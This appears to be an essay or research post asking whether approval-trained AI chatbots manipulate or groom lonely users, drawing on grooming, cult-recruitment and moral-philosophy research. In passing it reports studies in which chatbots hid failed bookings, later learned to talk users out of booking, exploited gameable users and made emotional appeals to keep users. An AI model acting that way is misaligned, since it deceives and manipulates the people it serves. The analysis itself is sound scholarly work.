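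Warning people that an AI will try to persuade them may not always reduce its influence. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI arguing against a conspiracy theory was about as persuasive when people were told its aim as when they weren't. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent did reduce its influence on people's views about British policy. One version of the disclosure showed people the chatbot's instructions, which may be harder to ignore than a general notice. The subject may also matter, since evidence against a conspiracy theory is equally good whoever presents it, while a policy argument depends more on what the speaker chooses to leave out.

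Such warnings would be hard to write for a chatbot trained on user approval, because there is no instruction that the company could disclose. The company could say only that past users had liked similar replies.

Experiments can more easily show that people like a chatbot than that they endorse how it changes them. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. They chose a pleasant conversation partner after a few minutes, and nobody had told them that it might make them less satisfied with their friends. Their choice therefore doesn't show that they endorsed that change.

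One way to test endorsement is to give people the information they lacked and see whether they change their minds. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. People rated the chatbots that promoted the theories as more informative and collaborative than the ones that debunked them. But when the researchers later corrected the false claims, the increase in belief disappeared. So people liked the influence at the time but did not stand by its result once they knew more, which is roughly the comparison Tarsney's definition of manipulation requires.

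That test works for beliefs because a false belief can be corrected. If the lonely user has come to prefer the chatbot's company, there may be no false belief whose correction would bring back her old preference. Researchers could instead ask people before they start and again afterwards whether they would welcome such a change, but some might object beforehand and approve afterwards, like Bob in the recommender example.

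## What research on grooming and cults says about purpose

People who study child sexual abuse have long known that victims may not object at the time. In *Sexual Violence and the Coach–Athlete Relationship*, Gaedicke, Schäfer and colleagues (2021) reviewed 25 studies and reported that some athletes saw sexual activity with a coach as wanted and only later recognized it as abuse. In *Toward a Universal Definition of Child Sexual Grooming*, Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic (2021) object to definitions that mention a child's "compliance", because the word suggests that the child agreed.

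Researchers in this field define grooming without regard to whether the victim minds, and many define it by the groomer's intent, which would exclude a chatbot that has none. Their findings also apply only partly to the lonely user, because she is an adult who can choose her own company. Her acceptance of each step counts for more than that of a child, who can't consent to sex whatever she says.

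### Five stages and 18 experts

The Sexual Grooming Model has five stages: selecting a victim, gaining access to the child and isolating them, developing trust, desensitizing the child to sexual content and physical contact, and maintaining the victim's silence or involvement after the abuse.

*Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers* (Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor, 2020) tested the model by surveying experts. The researchers collected 51 articles and books on grooming and wrote to the 44 authors they could reach, of whom 18 replied. These experts rated each stage from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (very relevant), and the researchers kept a stage if at least 78% gave it a 3 or 4. All five stages passed, with 17 experts endorsing access, trust and desensitization, and 16 endorsing victim selection and maintenance.

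The ratings are good evidence of what specialists mean by "grooming" but weaker evidence of what offenders do, because all 18 experts had published on the subject and the stages came from the same literature. The experts still accepted only 42 of the 77 specific behaviours that Winters and colleagues had found in that literature. The researchers had not yet compared the model with records of actual abuse, and they didn't know whether offenders go through every stage or follow this order.

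The ratings also don't show how often the same stages occur in harmless relationships. A good teacher may notice that a pupil is lonely, spend time with her and earn her trust. Bennett and O'Donohue (2014) point out in *The Construct of Grooming in Child Sexual Abuse* that adults who mean no harm may see the same needs in a vulnerable child and want to help, so a child's vulnerability isn't enough to identify grooming. Similarly, a chatbot that befriends a lonely teenager will match part of the grooming model whether or not anything is wrong.

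### Plan, aim or function

Many definitions of grooming require a plan. *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents* (Kaya and Erdem, 2026) reports that researchers have historically understood grooming as a "deliberate and strategic" process. Bennett and O'Donohue quote a 2010 definition that calls it "conscious, deliberate, and carefully orchestrated". By these definitions, David's chatbot did not groom the lonely user, because David planned nothing and there is no sign that the chatbot did.

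In their 2021 paper, Winters and colleagues argue that a definition of grooming should not require the process to be wholly conscious, since researchers have little evidence that offenders always know what they are doing. An offender may choose a vulnerable child without understanding why, or may not recognize a sexual motive until shortly before the abuse. Some offenders also persuade themselves that their behaviour is harmless. But Winters and colleagues maintain that a definition should name child sexual abuse as the intended outcome, whether or not the abuse happens. Their own definition begins by calling grooming "the deceptive process used by sexual abusers to facilitate sexual contact with a minor".

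An offender may intend an outcome without being fully conscious of it. Like Joan with her presents, he may have a motive that he would sincerely deny. This doesn't help much with David's chatbot, because somebody still needs to have the motive.

*Grooming and child sexual abuse in institutional contexts* (O'Leary, Koh and Dare, 2017), a research paper for an Australian public inquiry, takes a similar position. It says that an offender's behaviour may be planned or impulsive, but that a motive to commit or conceal abuse distinguishes grooming from normal behaviour. It favours a definition by the criminologist Anne-Marie McAlinden, which refers to a "vulnerable subject" and an "overall aim of facilitating exploitation". This definition could cover an adult like the lonely user, but it still requires an aim.

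Bennett and O'Donohue (2020), in *Identifying Grooming of Children for Sexual Abuse*, come closest to defining grooming without referring to the offender's purpose. They define it as inappropriate behaviour by an offender, before any abuse, that functions to make abuse more likely. They distinguish what a behaviour looks like from its function, since two acts that look the same can have different functions.

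Psychologists who study behaviour in this way usually take its function to be the consequence that keeps it going. If an offender repeats whatever has won children's trust before, the function of that behaviour is to win trust, even if the offender never reflects on it. This idea resembles the explanatory condition that Pepp and her colleagues propose for manipulation. But Bennett and O'Donohue refer to an offender and once write of the behaviour's "intended function", so they may not accept that grooming can happen without someone who wants to abuse a child.

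If we adapted their definition to chatbots by replacing abuse with harmful dependence, whether a chatbot's flattery counted as grooming would depend on how the company had trained or selected the chatbot. The lonely user might receive the same messages either way. If training rewarded only thumbs-up ratings, the flattery's function would be to win approval, and any dependence would be a side effect. If the company kept whichever version brought the most people back, and that version did so by making them dependent, then creating dependence would be part of the flattery's function.

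Researchers who define grooming by its purpose often measure it without asking about purpose. The review *Measuring Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence and Abuse* defines online grooming by an intent to exploit a young person sexually. It found 13 questionnaires on the subject, which mostly covered what people had experienced and how often. Only one also covered motives. Leaving motives out is sensible, because victims know what someone did but may not know why. But it means that researchers who survey grooming largely measure behaviour and assume the purpose behind it.

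### When kindness and grooming look alike

Purpose matters so much in this field because single acts of grooming often look like ordinary kindness. Most adults who give a child a present or extra attention are being nice. O'Leary and colleagues say grooming consists of many separate acts that may be neither criminal nor abusive on their own.

Closeness between a coach and an athlete is, by itself, a poor sign of grooming. Gaedicke and colleagues explain that good coaching depends on closeness and trust, which an abusive coach can exploit. In interview studies, some abused athletes described their relationship with the coach as too close. But in a Swedish survey of 477 current and former athletes, those who felt closer to their coaches reported less harassment and abuse. Closeness may protect athletes, or some who felt close to an abusive coach may not have regarded what happened as abuse.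 Treating closeness as a sign of grooming also does harm, since some coaches have stopped working with young people for fear of false suspicion.

The problem also arises in court. Bennett and O'Donohue describe a convicted offender in Las Vegas who wanted to appeal because a psychologist had testified that his behaviour was grooming. His lawyer asked, "How can you tell that this was in the mind of this guy?"

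Institutions can act against grooming without answering that question. O'Leary and colleagues conclude that the best protection may be policies that identify inappropriate behaviour and make everyone responsible for reporting it. If a club forbids coaches to message children privately, it can enforce the rule against a well-meaning coach as well as an abusive one. An AI company could likewise train a chatbot not to discourage people from seeing their friends, without first deciding whether the chatbot has a purpose. But breaking such a rule isn't the same as grooming, since a well-meaning coach can break it without grooming anyone.

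### Seeing the pattern afterwards

People find grooming much easier to recognize once they know the outcome. In *I Knew It All Along*, Winters and Jeglic (2016) gave 526 students a story about John, who coaches a boy called Robbie at baseball. In one version, John behaved in ways typical of grooming. A second version added that a court had convicted him of molesting 20 children, including Robbie. A third left out both the conviction and the suspicious behaviour.

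Students estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely John was to be a child molester. The researchers asked those who knew about his conviction to ignore it and give the estimate they would have made without it. The average was 17 for the harmless version, 31 for the version with grooming behaviour, and 61 for the version with the conviction. The grooming behaviour added 14 points, but knowing about the conviction added another 30. About three quarters of the students who knew about the conviction said that some of John's behaviour had seemed inappropriate, compared with about half of those who read the same events without the conviction.

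The students noticed something before they knew the outcome, but many attended a college that emphasizes criminal justice and may have been unusually alert. In *Stages of Sexual Grooming*, another experiment by the same researchers, participants were about equally suspicious of the person in the story whichever of six versions they read. *Hindsight bias in assessing child sexual abuse* (Scurich, Güney and Dietz, 2022) tested adults eligible for jury service, including 371 in the first of its two studies, and found that hindsight made them more suspicious too.

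Parents, lawyers and journalists usually read a chatbot's messages after someone has come to harm. A pattern of grooming may then seem obvious, even if hardly anyone would have noticed it as the messages arrived. They may be right about the pattern, but because of hindsight, their confidence is a poor guide to what the company could have foreseen, which matters for deciding whether it was reckless. A better test would ask people to judge a mix of conversations from users who did and didn't come to harm, without telling them the outcomes.

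Learning about grooming may not solve the problem. In a 2020 experiment, Bennett and O'Donohue gave 147 psychology students short scenarios involving an adult and a child. The students judged whether the adult's behaviour was appropriate, and whether it was grooming, not grooming or unclear. One group then watched a 15-minute video about judging behaviour by its function and context. Another watched a video of the sort of information about grooming found on the internet, and a third had no training. All three groups then judged more scenarios.

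| Training | Correct on grooming, before and after | Correct on other scenarios, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Function and context | 69%, then 77% | 69%, then 78% |
| Typical internet information | 66%, then 72% | 63%, then 60% |
| None | 69%, then 65% | 69%, then 79% |

The internet group did significantly worse than both other groups on the scenarios that weren't grooming. Two thirds of its mistakes on these scenarios were "unclear" answers, so the video seems to have made students doubtful more often than it led them to accuse an innocent adult. Bennett and O'Donohue conclude that looking up grooming online could leave people worse at identifying it than if they had not looked. The figures support a narrower conclusion, because the internet group's accuracy on these scenarios hardly changed, while the untrained group improved by 10 points, perhaps through practice or because the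 second set was easier. Across all the scenarios, the internet group did not score significantly worse than the untrained group.

The training on function did not significantly outperform no training either. Before any training, students correctly answered 89% of the questions about appropriateness but only 68% of those about grooming, so they were much better at judging whether an adult had behaved badly than what the behaviour was for. Professionals don't seem to do much better. *Development of an Online Training for the Identification of Sexually Deviant Grooming* (Bennett, 2018) reports overall accuracy of around 66%, including in a sample of professionals.

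The researchers counted as correct the answers they had agreed on. In real life, nobody can look up the function of an adult's behaviour towards a child. A chatbot's company could find out more about the function of its behaviour by retraining a copy with a different score.

### Cults, love bombing and "brainwashing"

Research on cults deals mainly with adults, who can leave and can legally agree to join, so in this respect it is closer to the lonely user's case. Much of it goes back to the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed people who had been through political re-education in Communist China. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), Lifton described eight features of the environments that had tried to remake them, including control over what people could hear and say, a demand for confession, and a doctrine that took precedence over personal experience. Many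 interviewees had been prisoners, so their situation was far more coercive than a conversation that a user can close.

Lifton also observed that people who manipulate others in such settings may believe that a higher purpose requires it. Someone can therefore be sincere about a goal and still carefully plan how to manipulate people to achieve it. A recruiter who believes that her group will save the world may still deceive people to recruit them.

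The psychologist Margaret Singer put more emphasis on deception. In *Cults in Our Midst* (1996), she described "love bombing", in which established members shower newcomers with flattery and attention. Singer called it a "deceptive ploy" in which members feign friendship, usually under their leaders' direction. Members of the Unification Church in the United States had coined the term in the 1970s.

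As with grooming, the attention itself doesn't show whether anything is wrong. The British psychologist Oliver James recommended love bombing to parents as a way of helping troubled children. The psychiatrist Dale Archer, writing about couples, distinguishes love bombing from courtship by what happens next. If the affection continues and the partner never starts devaluing the other person, it probably wasn't love bombing. By that standard, a chatbot that stays warm for years isn't love bombing anyone, while the AI boyfriend that blocked its user after arguments comes closer to it.

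Scholars disagree about how powerful these methods are. Singer and others thought that some groups could overcome a person's ability to choose, which popular accounts call "brainwashing". Many sociologists of religion rejected this. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Eileen Barker studied about 1,000 people who had attended Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who joined left within two years, so fewer than one in 20 became lasting members.

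In 1987, a board of the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a report on deceptive persuasion from a task force that Singer had chaired. The board said the report lacked scientific rigour, but it also said it didn't have enough information to take a position on the issue, so its decision did not rule out such influence.

Barker's figures are strong evidence against the idea that the workshops could convert almost anyone. They don't rule out manipulation, because a method can fail with most people and still exploit the few who respond. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained exploited rare gameable users in this way. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that brainwashing better explains why some members find it so hard to leave than why they join. On that view, researchers studying companion apps should focus more on what happens when people try to stop using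 them than on how they sign up.

### The sincere recruiter

Cult recruiters have often been through the process themselves. Steven Hassan joined the Unification Church as a student in the 1970s, recruited others while he believed in it, and became one of its best-known critics after he left.

In an invented example, Ruth was lonely in her first term at university when a member of a small religious group invited her to dinner. Everyone there was interested in her. Within a year she had moved into the group's house and rarely saw her old friends, and she is sure joining was the best decision of her life. Now she notices Tom eating alone. She remembers how she felt, invites him to dinner and gives him the same welcome. Her affection is sincere, and she would be horrified if anyone called it a technique.

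Tom may go through the same sequence as a cynical recruiter's target. He is lonely, he comes to trust the group, and he sees his friends less. But Ruth isn't trying to exploit or mislead him. By Noggle's 1996 test she isn't manipulating him, because she is moving him towards what she regards as the right beliefs and feelings. On Baron's account, whether she is manipulating him depends on whether she is reckless. She wants Tom to join, but she may have no reason to doubt that joining will be good for him.

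The purpose may belong to the group's leaders. If they designed the dinners to win unpaid workers, they are manipulating Tom through Ruth, much as Anna manipulates users through her chatbot. But the leaders may be sincere too. Suppose dozens of small groups start out greeting visitors differently, and most of those that greet them coolly soon run out of members. Thirty years later, nearly all the surviving groups will greet visitors warmly, even if nobody ever compared the methods. The warm welcome would be common because it wins and keeps recruits, just as an A/B test can leave a website with whichever page sells most.

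The warm welcome could then meet the explanatory condition even if nobody planned to manipulate Tom. If it also bypassed his judgement, he would have been manipulated on Pepp and her colleagues' account. It would not be grooming under the 2021 definition, because nobody intends to abuse him.

 Whether it is grooming in McAlinden's broader sense depends on whether someone in the group aims to exploit its members.

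Ruth is only a partial model for David's chatbot. She doesn't aim to manipulate Tom, but she does aim to get him to join, and she has beliefs that evidence could change. If a former member told her how many people had lost touch with their families, she might stop inviting students to dinner. If she ignored the warning, she would be more like Carla, the reckless engineer. Ruth's case shows that the pattern can occur without a wish to exploit anyone, but it doesn't show that the pattern can occur without any intentions.

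### Where the likeness to AI fails

The table compares features of grooming and cult recruitment with findings about AI systems from experiments and records of real use.

| Feature | In grooming or cult recruitment | Observed in AI systems | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of the vulnerable | An offender or recruiter looks for someone in need | A chatbot trained on approval treated gameable simulated users worse than others | Users approach the chatbot, and it could learn to use any cue that predicted approval, even a favourite colour |
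| Trust | Attention and affection create attachment | People trusted flattering chatbots more | The warmth may not be a means to anything beyond approval or continued use |
| Isolation | The person loses contact with friends and family | Some chatbots criticized users' partners or offered themselves as company | Three weeks with a flattering chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others |
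| Gradual normalization | Small steps lead towards abuse or full commitment | After three weeks, people were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from a flattering chatbot as from friends and family | Most of the change came early, and it led towards no particular act |
| Secrecy | The offender hides the purpose and encourages silence | A chatbot trained on approval hid failed bookings | It hid a fact from the user, not the relationship from other people |
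| Retention | The offender keeps the victim involved, or the group makes leaving hard | Some companion apps made emotional appeals when users tried to leave | Training on heart emoji taught Meta's chatbot to say goodbye more often |
| Planned abuse | The offender intends it from some point in the process | No study described here found a chatbot preparing a user for later abuse | The system's score may reward each reply for its own sake |

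No single AI system in these studies showed all the features, so combining the findings could produce a convincing description of a groomer that nobody has observed. The evidence on selection comes from simulated users, that on isolation partly from companion apps, and that on normalization from an experiment with paid volunteers.

The most important difference is the lack of planned abuse, because the plan is what makes the earlier stages grooming. An adult who notices a lonely child and earns her trust without planning to abuse her may just be a good teacher. The lonely user's chatbot will probably keep flattering her, but the flattery isn't known to prepare her for anything else. If the company exploits her, it does so through the relationship itself, by taking her money or her time.

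A friendly relationship can end in harm that no one planned. After weeks of friendly conversation, a chatbot might send a child sexual messages because it is continuing a role-play. The child would have experienced trust followed by abuse, the order that the Sexual Grooming Model describes. But the earlier friendliness would not have been preparation for the abuse unless something connected the two.

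Training with a long horizon could reinforce early warmth for what it made possible months later, even if nobody had planned the sequence. Williams and colleagues tried longer training runs and found no evidence of this, but those runs were far shorter than months of use.

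## Whether condemnation depends on purpose, pattern or effect

Suppose the lonely user receives the same messages for six months from one of three senders. The first is Victor, a fraudster who means to ask for her savings once she trusts nobody else but hasn't asked yet. The second is Grace, who met her own closest friends online. Like the sincere recruiter Ruth, Grace believes everything she writes, including that people who cancel dinners aren't worth keeping as friends. The third is David's chatbot, which nobody built to isolate anyone. In each case the messages take the user's side against her friend, and she ends up spending most evenings at home with her phone.

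We can ask whether anyone wronged her, whether anyone is to blame, and whether there is reason to stop the messages. The last question is the easiest. If the evenings at home are bad for her, that is a reason to stop the messages, whoever or whatever is writing them. Stopping them is more urgent if the writer is Victor, who will soon ask for her savings. The remedy also depends on the writer, since her friends could argue with Grace, but David would have to retrain his chatbot.

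A bad effect alone doesn't give her a complaint against anybody, since a broken leg would have kept her home on the same evenings. A good effect doesn't always remove a complaint, either. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He has probably done her good, but it would have been better to help her another way. Few if any philosophers think that manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does. Most people would also condemn Victor before he took any money, even if the user had enjoyed the six months, so they must be condemning something besides the effect.

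### Whether a purpose can make an act wrong

The doctrine of double effect is the traditional view that a person's intentions can affect whether causing harm is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence as long as he doesn't intend the death. Later versions hold that someone may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong.

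The standard example of the doctrine of double effect has two pilots on the same side of a just war. One bombs a military facility and foresees that the blast will kill the children in the hospital next door. The other drops the same bombs on the same facility in order to kill the children and frighten the enemy into surrender. Defenders of the doctrine say that the first pilot may be acting permissibly and the second is not.

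Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who asks in advance whether he may drop his bombs. It would be very odd to reply that it depends on what he would intend, as if he should settle the question by examining his own mind. Holton describes the underlying idea as looking outward, at the action and its consequences. Thomson suspects that people confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the person doing it is bad. A dying patient who needs a painkiller shouldn't have to wait for a doctor with better motives just because his own doctor dislikes him and relishes the thought that the drug will kill him.

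In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose five patients need transplants, and a sixth will die without a medicine that the hospital has in stock. If the doctors withheld the medicine, they could use his organs to save the five. Everyone Scanlon asked thought withholding it was wrong. He argues that it is wrong because the need for organs doesn't justify an exception to the duty to treat the sixth patient, rather than because the doctors would be aiming at his death. He thinks people miss this because they use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticize how somebody else decided, and intentions matter mainly to the criticism.

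If Thomson and Scanlon are right, the main objection to telling the user that she deserves better than her friend is that it encourages a vulnerable person to drop a friend for no good reason. That objection applies equally to Victor, Grace and the company. Victor's plan makes him a much worse person than Grace, but it doesn't make an otherwise acceptable message wrong.

McMahan (2009) defends the older view in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*. He agrees that people don't decide what is permissible by inspecting their intentions, since they usually settle their intentions only after deciding what is permissible. But the second pilot already has a reason for dropping the bombs, and we can tell him that it would be wrong to act on that reason. McMahan cites Warren Quinn's suggestion that people's rights protect them more strongly against intended harm than against harm that is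 merely foreseen.

Frances Kamm replies that the children have no such right, because the pilot's reasons make no difference to what happens to them. McMahan answers with another case, in which a bystander can save an innocent man from a murderer only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of the bystander's bones. The bystander may refuse, but it would still seem wrong for him to shoot the innocent man first to preserve his organs for transplants, even though the man would have died then anyway. So an act can be wrong because of something that leaves the victim no worse off. This is a good reply to Kamm's argument, but it shows only that the difference between killing and letting die can matter in this way, not that intentions can.

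*Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010) describes a case closer to that of the messages. Someone tells your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of a talent competition in disgust. It is true, and your friends would have found out eventually, but he says it only to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks calling this deliberate humiliation is enough to explain what is wrong with it, because the purpose is part of what the act is. Similarly, Victor is already preparing someone to be robbed when he sends his first friendly message, and Grace isn't, even if she sends the same words.

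The user may have a special complaint against Victor whichever side is right. According to Lillehammer, Scanlon accepts that intentions can affect permissibility indirectly, for instance when somebody enters a relationship only because she believes the other person has certain motives. If she is mistaken, it is wrong to exploit her mistake. The lonely user confides in Victor because she thinks he likes her. His message "I love talking to you" is a lie and can mislead her, even though the same words are true when Grace writes them.

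The same sentence may not be a lie when the chatbot says it, because there may be nobody behind the words who disbelieves them. But if she confides in the chatbot because she thinks it cares about her, and the company knows this and profits from it, her complaint against the company is more like her complaint against Victor than any she has against Grace. The company could avoid this complaint by making sure she understood what the chatbot was, but it would still have to answer for the advice.

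### What else a purpose does

Even if a purpose can't make an acceptable act wrong, it can make a wrong act worse. It can also help us predict what someone will do next and explain why a series of acts belongs together. An optimization process can do some of these things too.

Prediction is the clearest case, because knowing Victor's purpose would help us foresee a new kind of act, while knowing what a chatbot was trained to maximize mostly helps us foresee more of the same. If we knew Victor's plan, we could predict that he would ask for money, although he has never mentioned it. If we know that a company trained its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, we can predict that the chatbot will probably take the user's side the next time she complains, and perhaps flatter her about her work as well. We would have no reason to expect it to ask for her savings unless training had rewarded something similar.

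A plan also explains how Victor's compliments, his criticism of the user's friend and his eventual request fit together, with each preparing for the next. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, borrow a comparison from William James to describe what is distinctive about intentions. Romeo will find a way around a wall that separates him from Juliet, but iron filings drawn to a magnet will not find a way around an obstacle. Likewise, if the friend apologized, Victor would look for another way to separate her from the user.

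A finished chatbot may not look for another way to reach an outcome when one way is blocked. If a user stopped complaining about her friend, for example, it might talk about something else. But repeated training can find ways round obstacles. When Williams and colleagues filtered out a chatbot's lies about failed bookings, further training taught it to talk users out of booking, though nobody was looking for another way to hide the failures.

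That is still not a plan that lasts for months. For a system to learn to use early replies to set up later ones, its training would have to score results over a similarly long period.

It is harder to see how optimization could make the messages worse in the way Victor's purpose does. The philosopher Claudia Mills says that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". This describes optimizing for a thumbs-up score rather well, but part of the insult is that somebody who could have reasoned with you chose to manipulate you instead. Massimo Renzo, whose view is also in the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, thinks that a manipulator uses your ability to make choices for his own ends. David's chatbot has no obvious ends of its own, so any insult has to come from the people who train it and keep it running.

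### How she came to have the preference

Some philosophers think that whether a preference is really a person's own depends on how she acquired it. On that view, the pattern of the messages might explain what is wrong with them, regardless of what anyone intended.

Alfred Mele's best-known example, from the 1990s, concerns two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because of values she developed herself over many years. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things, until her dean has brainwashers secretly give her values like Ann's. Beth now endorses her new life as fully as Ann endorses hers. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and revise her own values. Since the two women now think alike, the difference must lie in their histories.

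The lonely user's values changed over six months, and she thought about each message and could have disagreed with any of them, so her case is not much like Beth's. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation treats wholesale reprogramming as a separate subject from everyday tactics such as guilt trips, and says that few people have explored how the two are connected.

John Christman's historical account of autonomy suits gradual change better. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention, and if nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. Someone could apply this test to the lonely user by showing her all six months of messages and explaining why the sender kept taking her side. If she said she didn't want her view of her friends to have been formed that way, her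 new preference would not be fully her own.

This test can give different results for the three senders, even though it doesn't mention purposes. The user would probably be horrified to learn about Victor's plan, but she might be touched to learn that Grace had meant every word. It is harder to guess how she would react if she learned that the chatbot agreed with her because other people in her mood had clicked thumbs-up. A sender's purpose can therefore matter to her autonomy because she cares about it.

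Historical accounts of autonomy are better at identifying what the lonely user has lost than at showing that anyone wronged her. If a brain injury made her indifferent to her friends, that indifference would not be her own in Christman's sense, but no one would have wronged her. Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation usually undermines autonomy, because the target still makes her own choice and an autonomous person might welcome some manipulation, such as the kind that often occurs when people fall in love. Buss's critics can reply that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to achieve their chosen goals. This reply applies best to the user's first few weeks, when she still wanted to see her friends and the messages made that harder.

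### Approving every step

Suppose the user at first thinks a good week includes five evenings with friends. She will accept any change that leaves her within one evening of her current ideal, and once she is used to the change, the new number becomes her ideal. Four evenings sounds reasonable to her, and a month later, so does three. After five steps she spends no evenings with friends and thinks this is how things should be, though by her original standard she would have rejected even three.

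She accepts a new ideal number of evenings if it differs from her current ideal by no more than one, and it then becomes her current ideal. After *n* steps, her ideal can have moved by as much as *n* evenings in either direction, although she has approved of every step. The same rule could turn a recluse into someone who sees friends five nights a week, and the former recluse would be equally sure that the change was an improvement.

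Her approval at the end is therefore very weak evidence that the change was good, because she would have approved wherever the steps had led. It does show that she is content, which has some importance. Victor and the company can also point out that nobody forced her. But neither can show that the influence was harmless just by proving that she agreed to each step.

Judging everything by a person's original standard isn't a good alternative, because people often come to value things that once didn't interest them. A rule that always favoured their earlier selves would count nearly all such changes as losses. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with Diana, who dislikes her AI trainer's nudges now but would later be glad of them.

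A better test would use standards that the messages have not altered. Someone could ask the user whether she would want her younger sister to make the same change, or whether she thinks it fair to drop a friend without asking why the friend cancelled. She could also spend a month without the messages. If she started to miss her friends, that would suggest that her preference had depended on continual encouragement. If she didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the change might have lasted for good reasons or merely because she had forgotten what evenings with them were like.

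### Friendship and education

The obvious objection to condemning gradual, unplanned change that people approve of afterwards is that this would also condemn much of ordinary life, including the influence of friends and teachers. Someone who shares a flat with a jazz lover may start by tolerating the music and end up going to concerts every week, though neither of them planned it. A pupil who thinks history is dull may come to love it, and she will judge each new book by standards she learned from earlier ones.

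This objection refutes anyone who condemns the pattern simply because it is gradual and unplanned. The jazz lover's delight in jazz is also weak evidence that learning to like it was a good use of his time. We accept the change because we have other reasons to think well of it, and because he could easily have turned against jazz.

Good teaching also makes it easier for people to discover that they are wrong, whereas the messages make it harder. A history teacher who shows pupils how to compare documents makes them better at finding mistakes, including the teacher's. Suppose the lonely user's friend had cancelled dinner because her child was ill. After months of hearing that the friend doesn't deserve her, the user is less likely to ask why the friend cancelled, and so less likely to find out.

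Friendship is a harder comparison, since friends often flatter each other and don't always improve each other's judgement. But most friends eventually get bored or disagree, and they have needs of their own. Most people also have more than one friend. People worry when these checks are missing. If two friends encouraged each other to cut off everyone else, their families would be right to be concerned, even if both friends were sincere.

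If Grace sent nothing but agreement for six months, there would be something wrong with her friendship too. So the pattern can matter without any bad purpose, but the important part is how well the user can still discover and correct a mistake. A chatbot that asked the user whether her friend often cancelled could change her just as gradually while leaving her much better able to do this.

### How people judge manipulated agents

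Psychologists have studied whether a manipulator's intentions affect how people judge someone who does wrong under his influence. In Phillips and Shaw's *Manipulating morality*, 78 adults in the United States read about a government that caused a food shortage and a group of hungry workers who then raided a village and killed people. In one version, the government caused the shortage to provoke the attack. In the other, it destroyed the food by accident. The workers knew nothing about the government's intentions in either version, but participants blamed the workers less when the government planned the attack (4.35 against 5.32).

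In a second experiment, with 334 people, the government always planned an attack on a particular village. People blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked that village than when they attacked a different one (3.89 versus 4.27), but blamed the government about equally in both cases. Further experiments suggested that this was because people were more inclined to say the government had made the workers do it when the workers did what the government had intended.

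In the first experiment, the government that acted accidentally also didn't foresee the attack, so the result doesn't show whether foresight alone would have been enough. Murray and Lombrozo separated foresight from intention in seven experiments, each with 480 people and the same six stories. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and a man called Cedric hits his head and dies. The researchers varied what the tourist knew and wanted, and people rated how responsible the businessman was on a scale from 1 to 7. The table describes the conditions using the tourist's story, but the averages cover all six stories.

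| What the researchers added | Businessman's responsibility without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The tourist foresees how the businessman will react | 3.92 | 4.13 (no significant difference) |
| The tourist also intends that reaction | 4.93 | 4.53 |
| The tourist also intends Cedric's death* | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| The tourist uses a drug that makes the businessman want to kill* | 5.42 | 3.63 |

*In these two rows, the businessman intends Cedric's death too.

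Foresight alone had no detectable effect on how responsible people held the businessman. Intention reduced his responsibility somewhat, and bypassing his normal reasoning reduced it most. But the tourist always used the drug on purpose, so the experiment can't show how people would judge someone whose reasoning had been bypassed by accident. A 2013 study by Feltz, which Murray and Lombrozo mention, comes closer to testing this. People excused a man less when a brain tumour had influenced him than when another person had done so deliberately.

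These experiments are only indirectly relevant to the lonely user, who has mainly harmed herself. But the messages could have led her to write her friend a cruel letter. People would then probably blame her less if Victor had wanted her to write it than if the chatbot's flattery had happened to lead to it. That difference seems hard to justify, because she would have received the same messages and had the same reasons in both cases.

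Murray and Lombrozo also asked how responsible the tourist was, which is more relevant to the makers of a chatbot. His rating was about half a point higher when he foresaw the businessman's reaction than when he didn't, and about a point higher again when he intended it. So people might well regard Ben, who foresees that users will withdraw from their friends, as more responsible than David and less responsible than Anna.

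They might also judge the act itself differently. Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues, in *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, found that an agent's intentions affect whether people consider an act morally wrong. Thomson and Scanlon could accept this as evidence of how people ordinarily think and still maintain that ordinary thinking is confused. Conversely, Joshua Knobe's research, described in the encyclopedia's entry on double effect, found that people are more likely to call an effect intentional if they disapprove of it. Someone who is appalled by what happened to the lonely user may therefore be too quick to conclude that the company meant it to happen.

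Intentions matter more in some circumstances than in others. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, argue that people look for information about a wrongdoer's intentions when they expect it to be worth the effort, and otherwise ignore it. They add that signs of an accident count for more when the wrongdoer is a relative rather than a stranger. Phillips and Shaw cite earlier research in which intentions mattered less for offences that provoke disgust, such as incest, than for offences that cause harm. If the same is true of sexual grooming, people may condemn a chatbot that sends sexual messages to a child, whatever the cause, but care much more about intentions when the user is a lonely adult.

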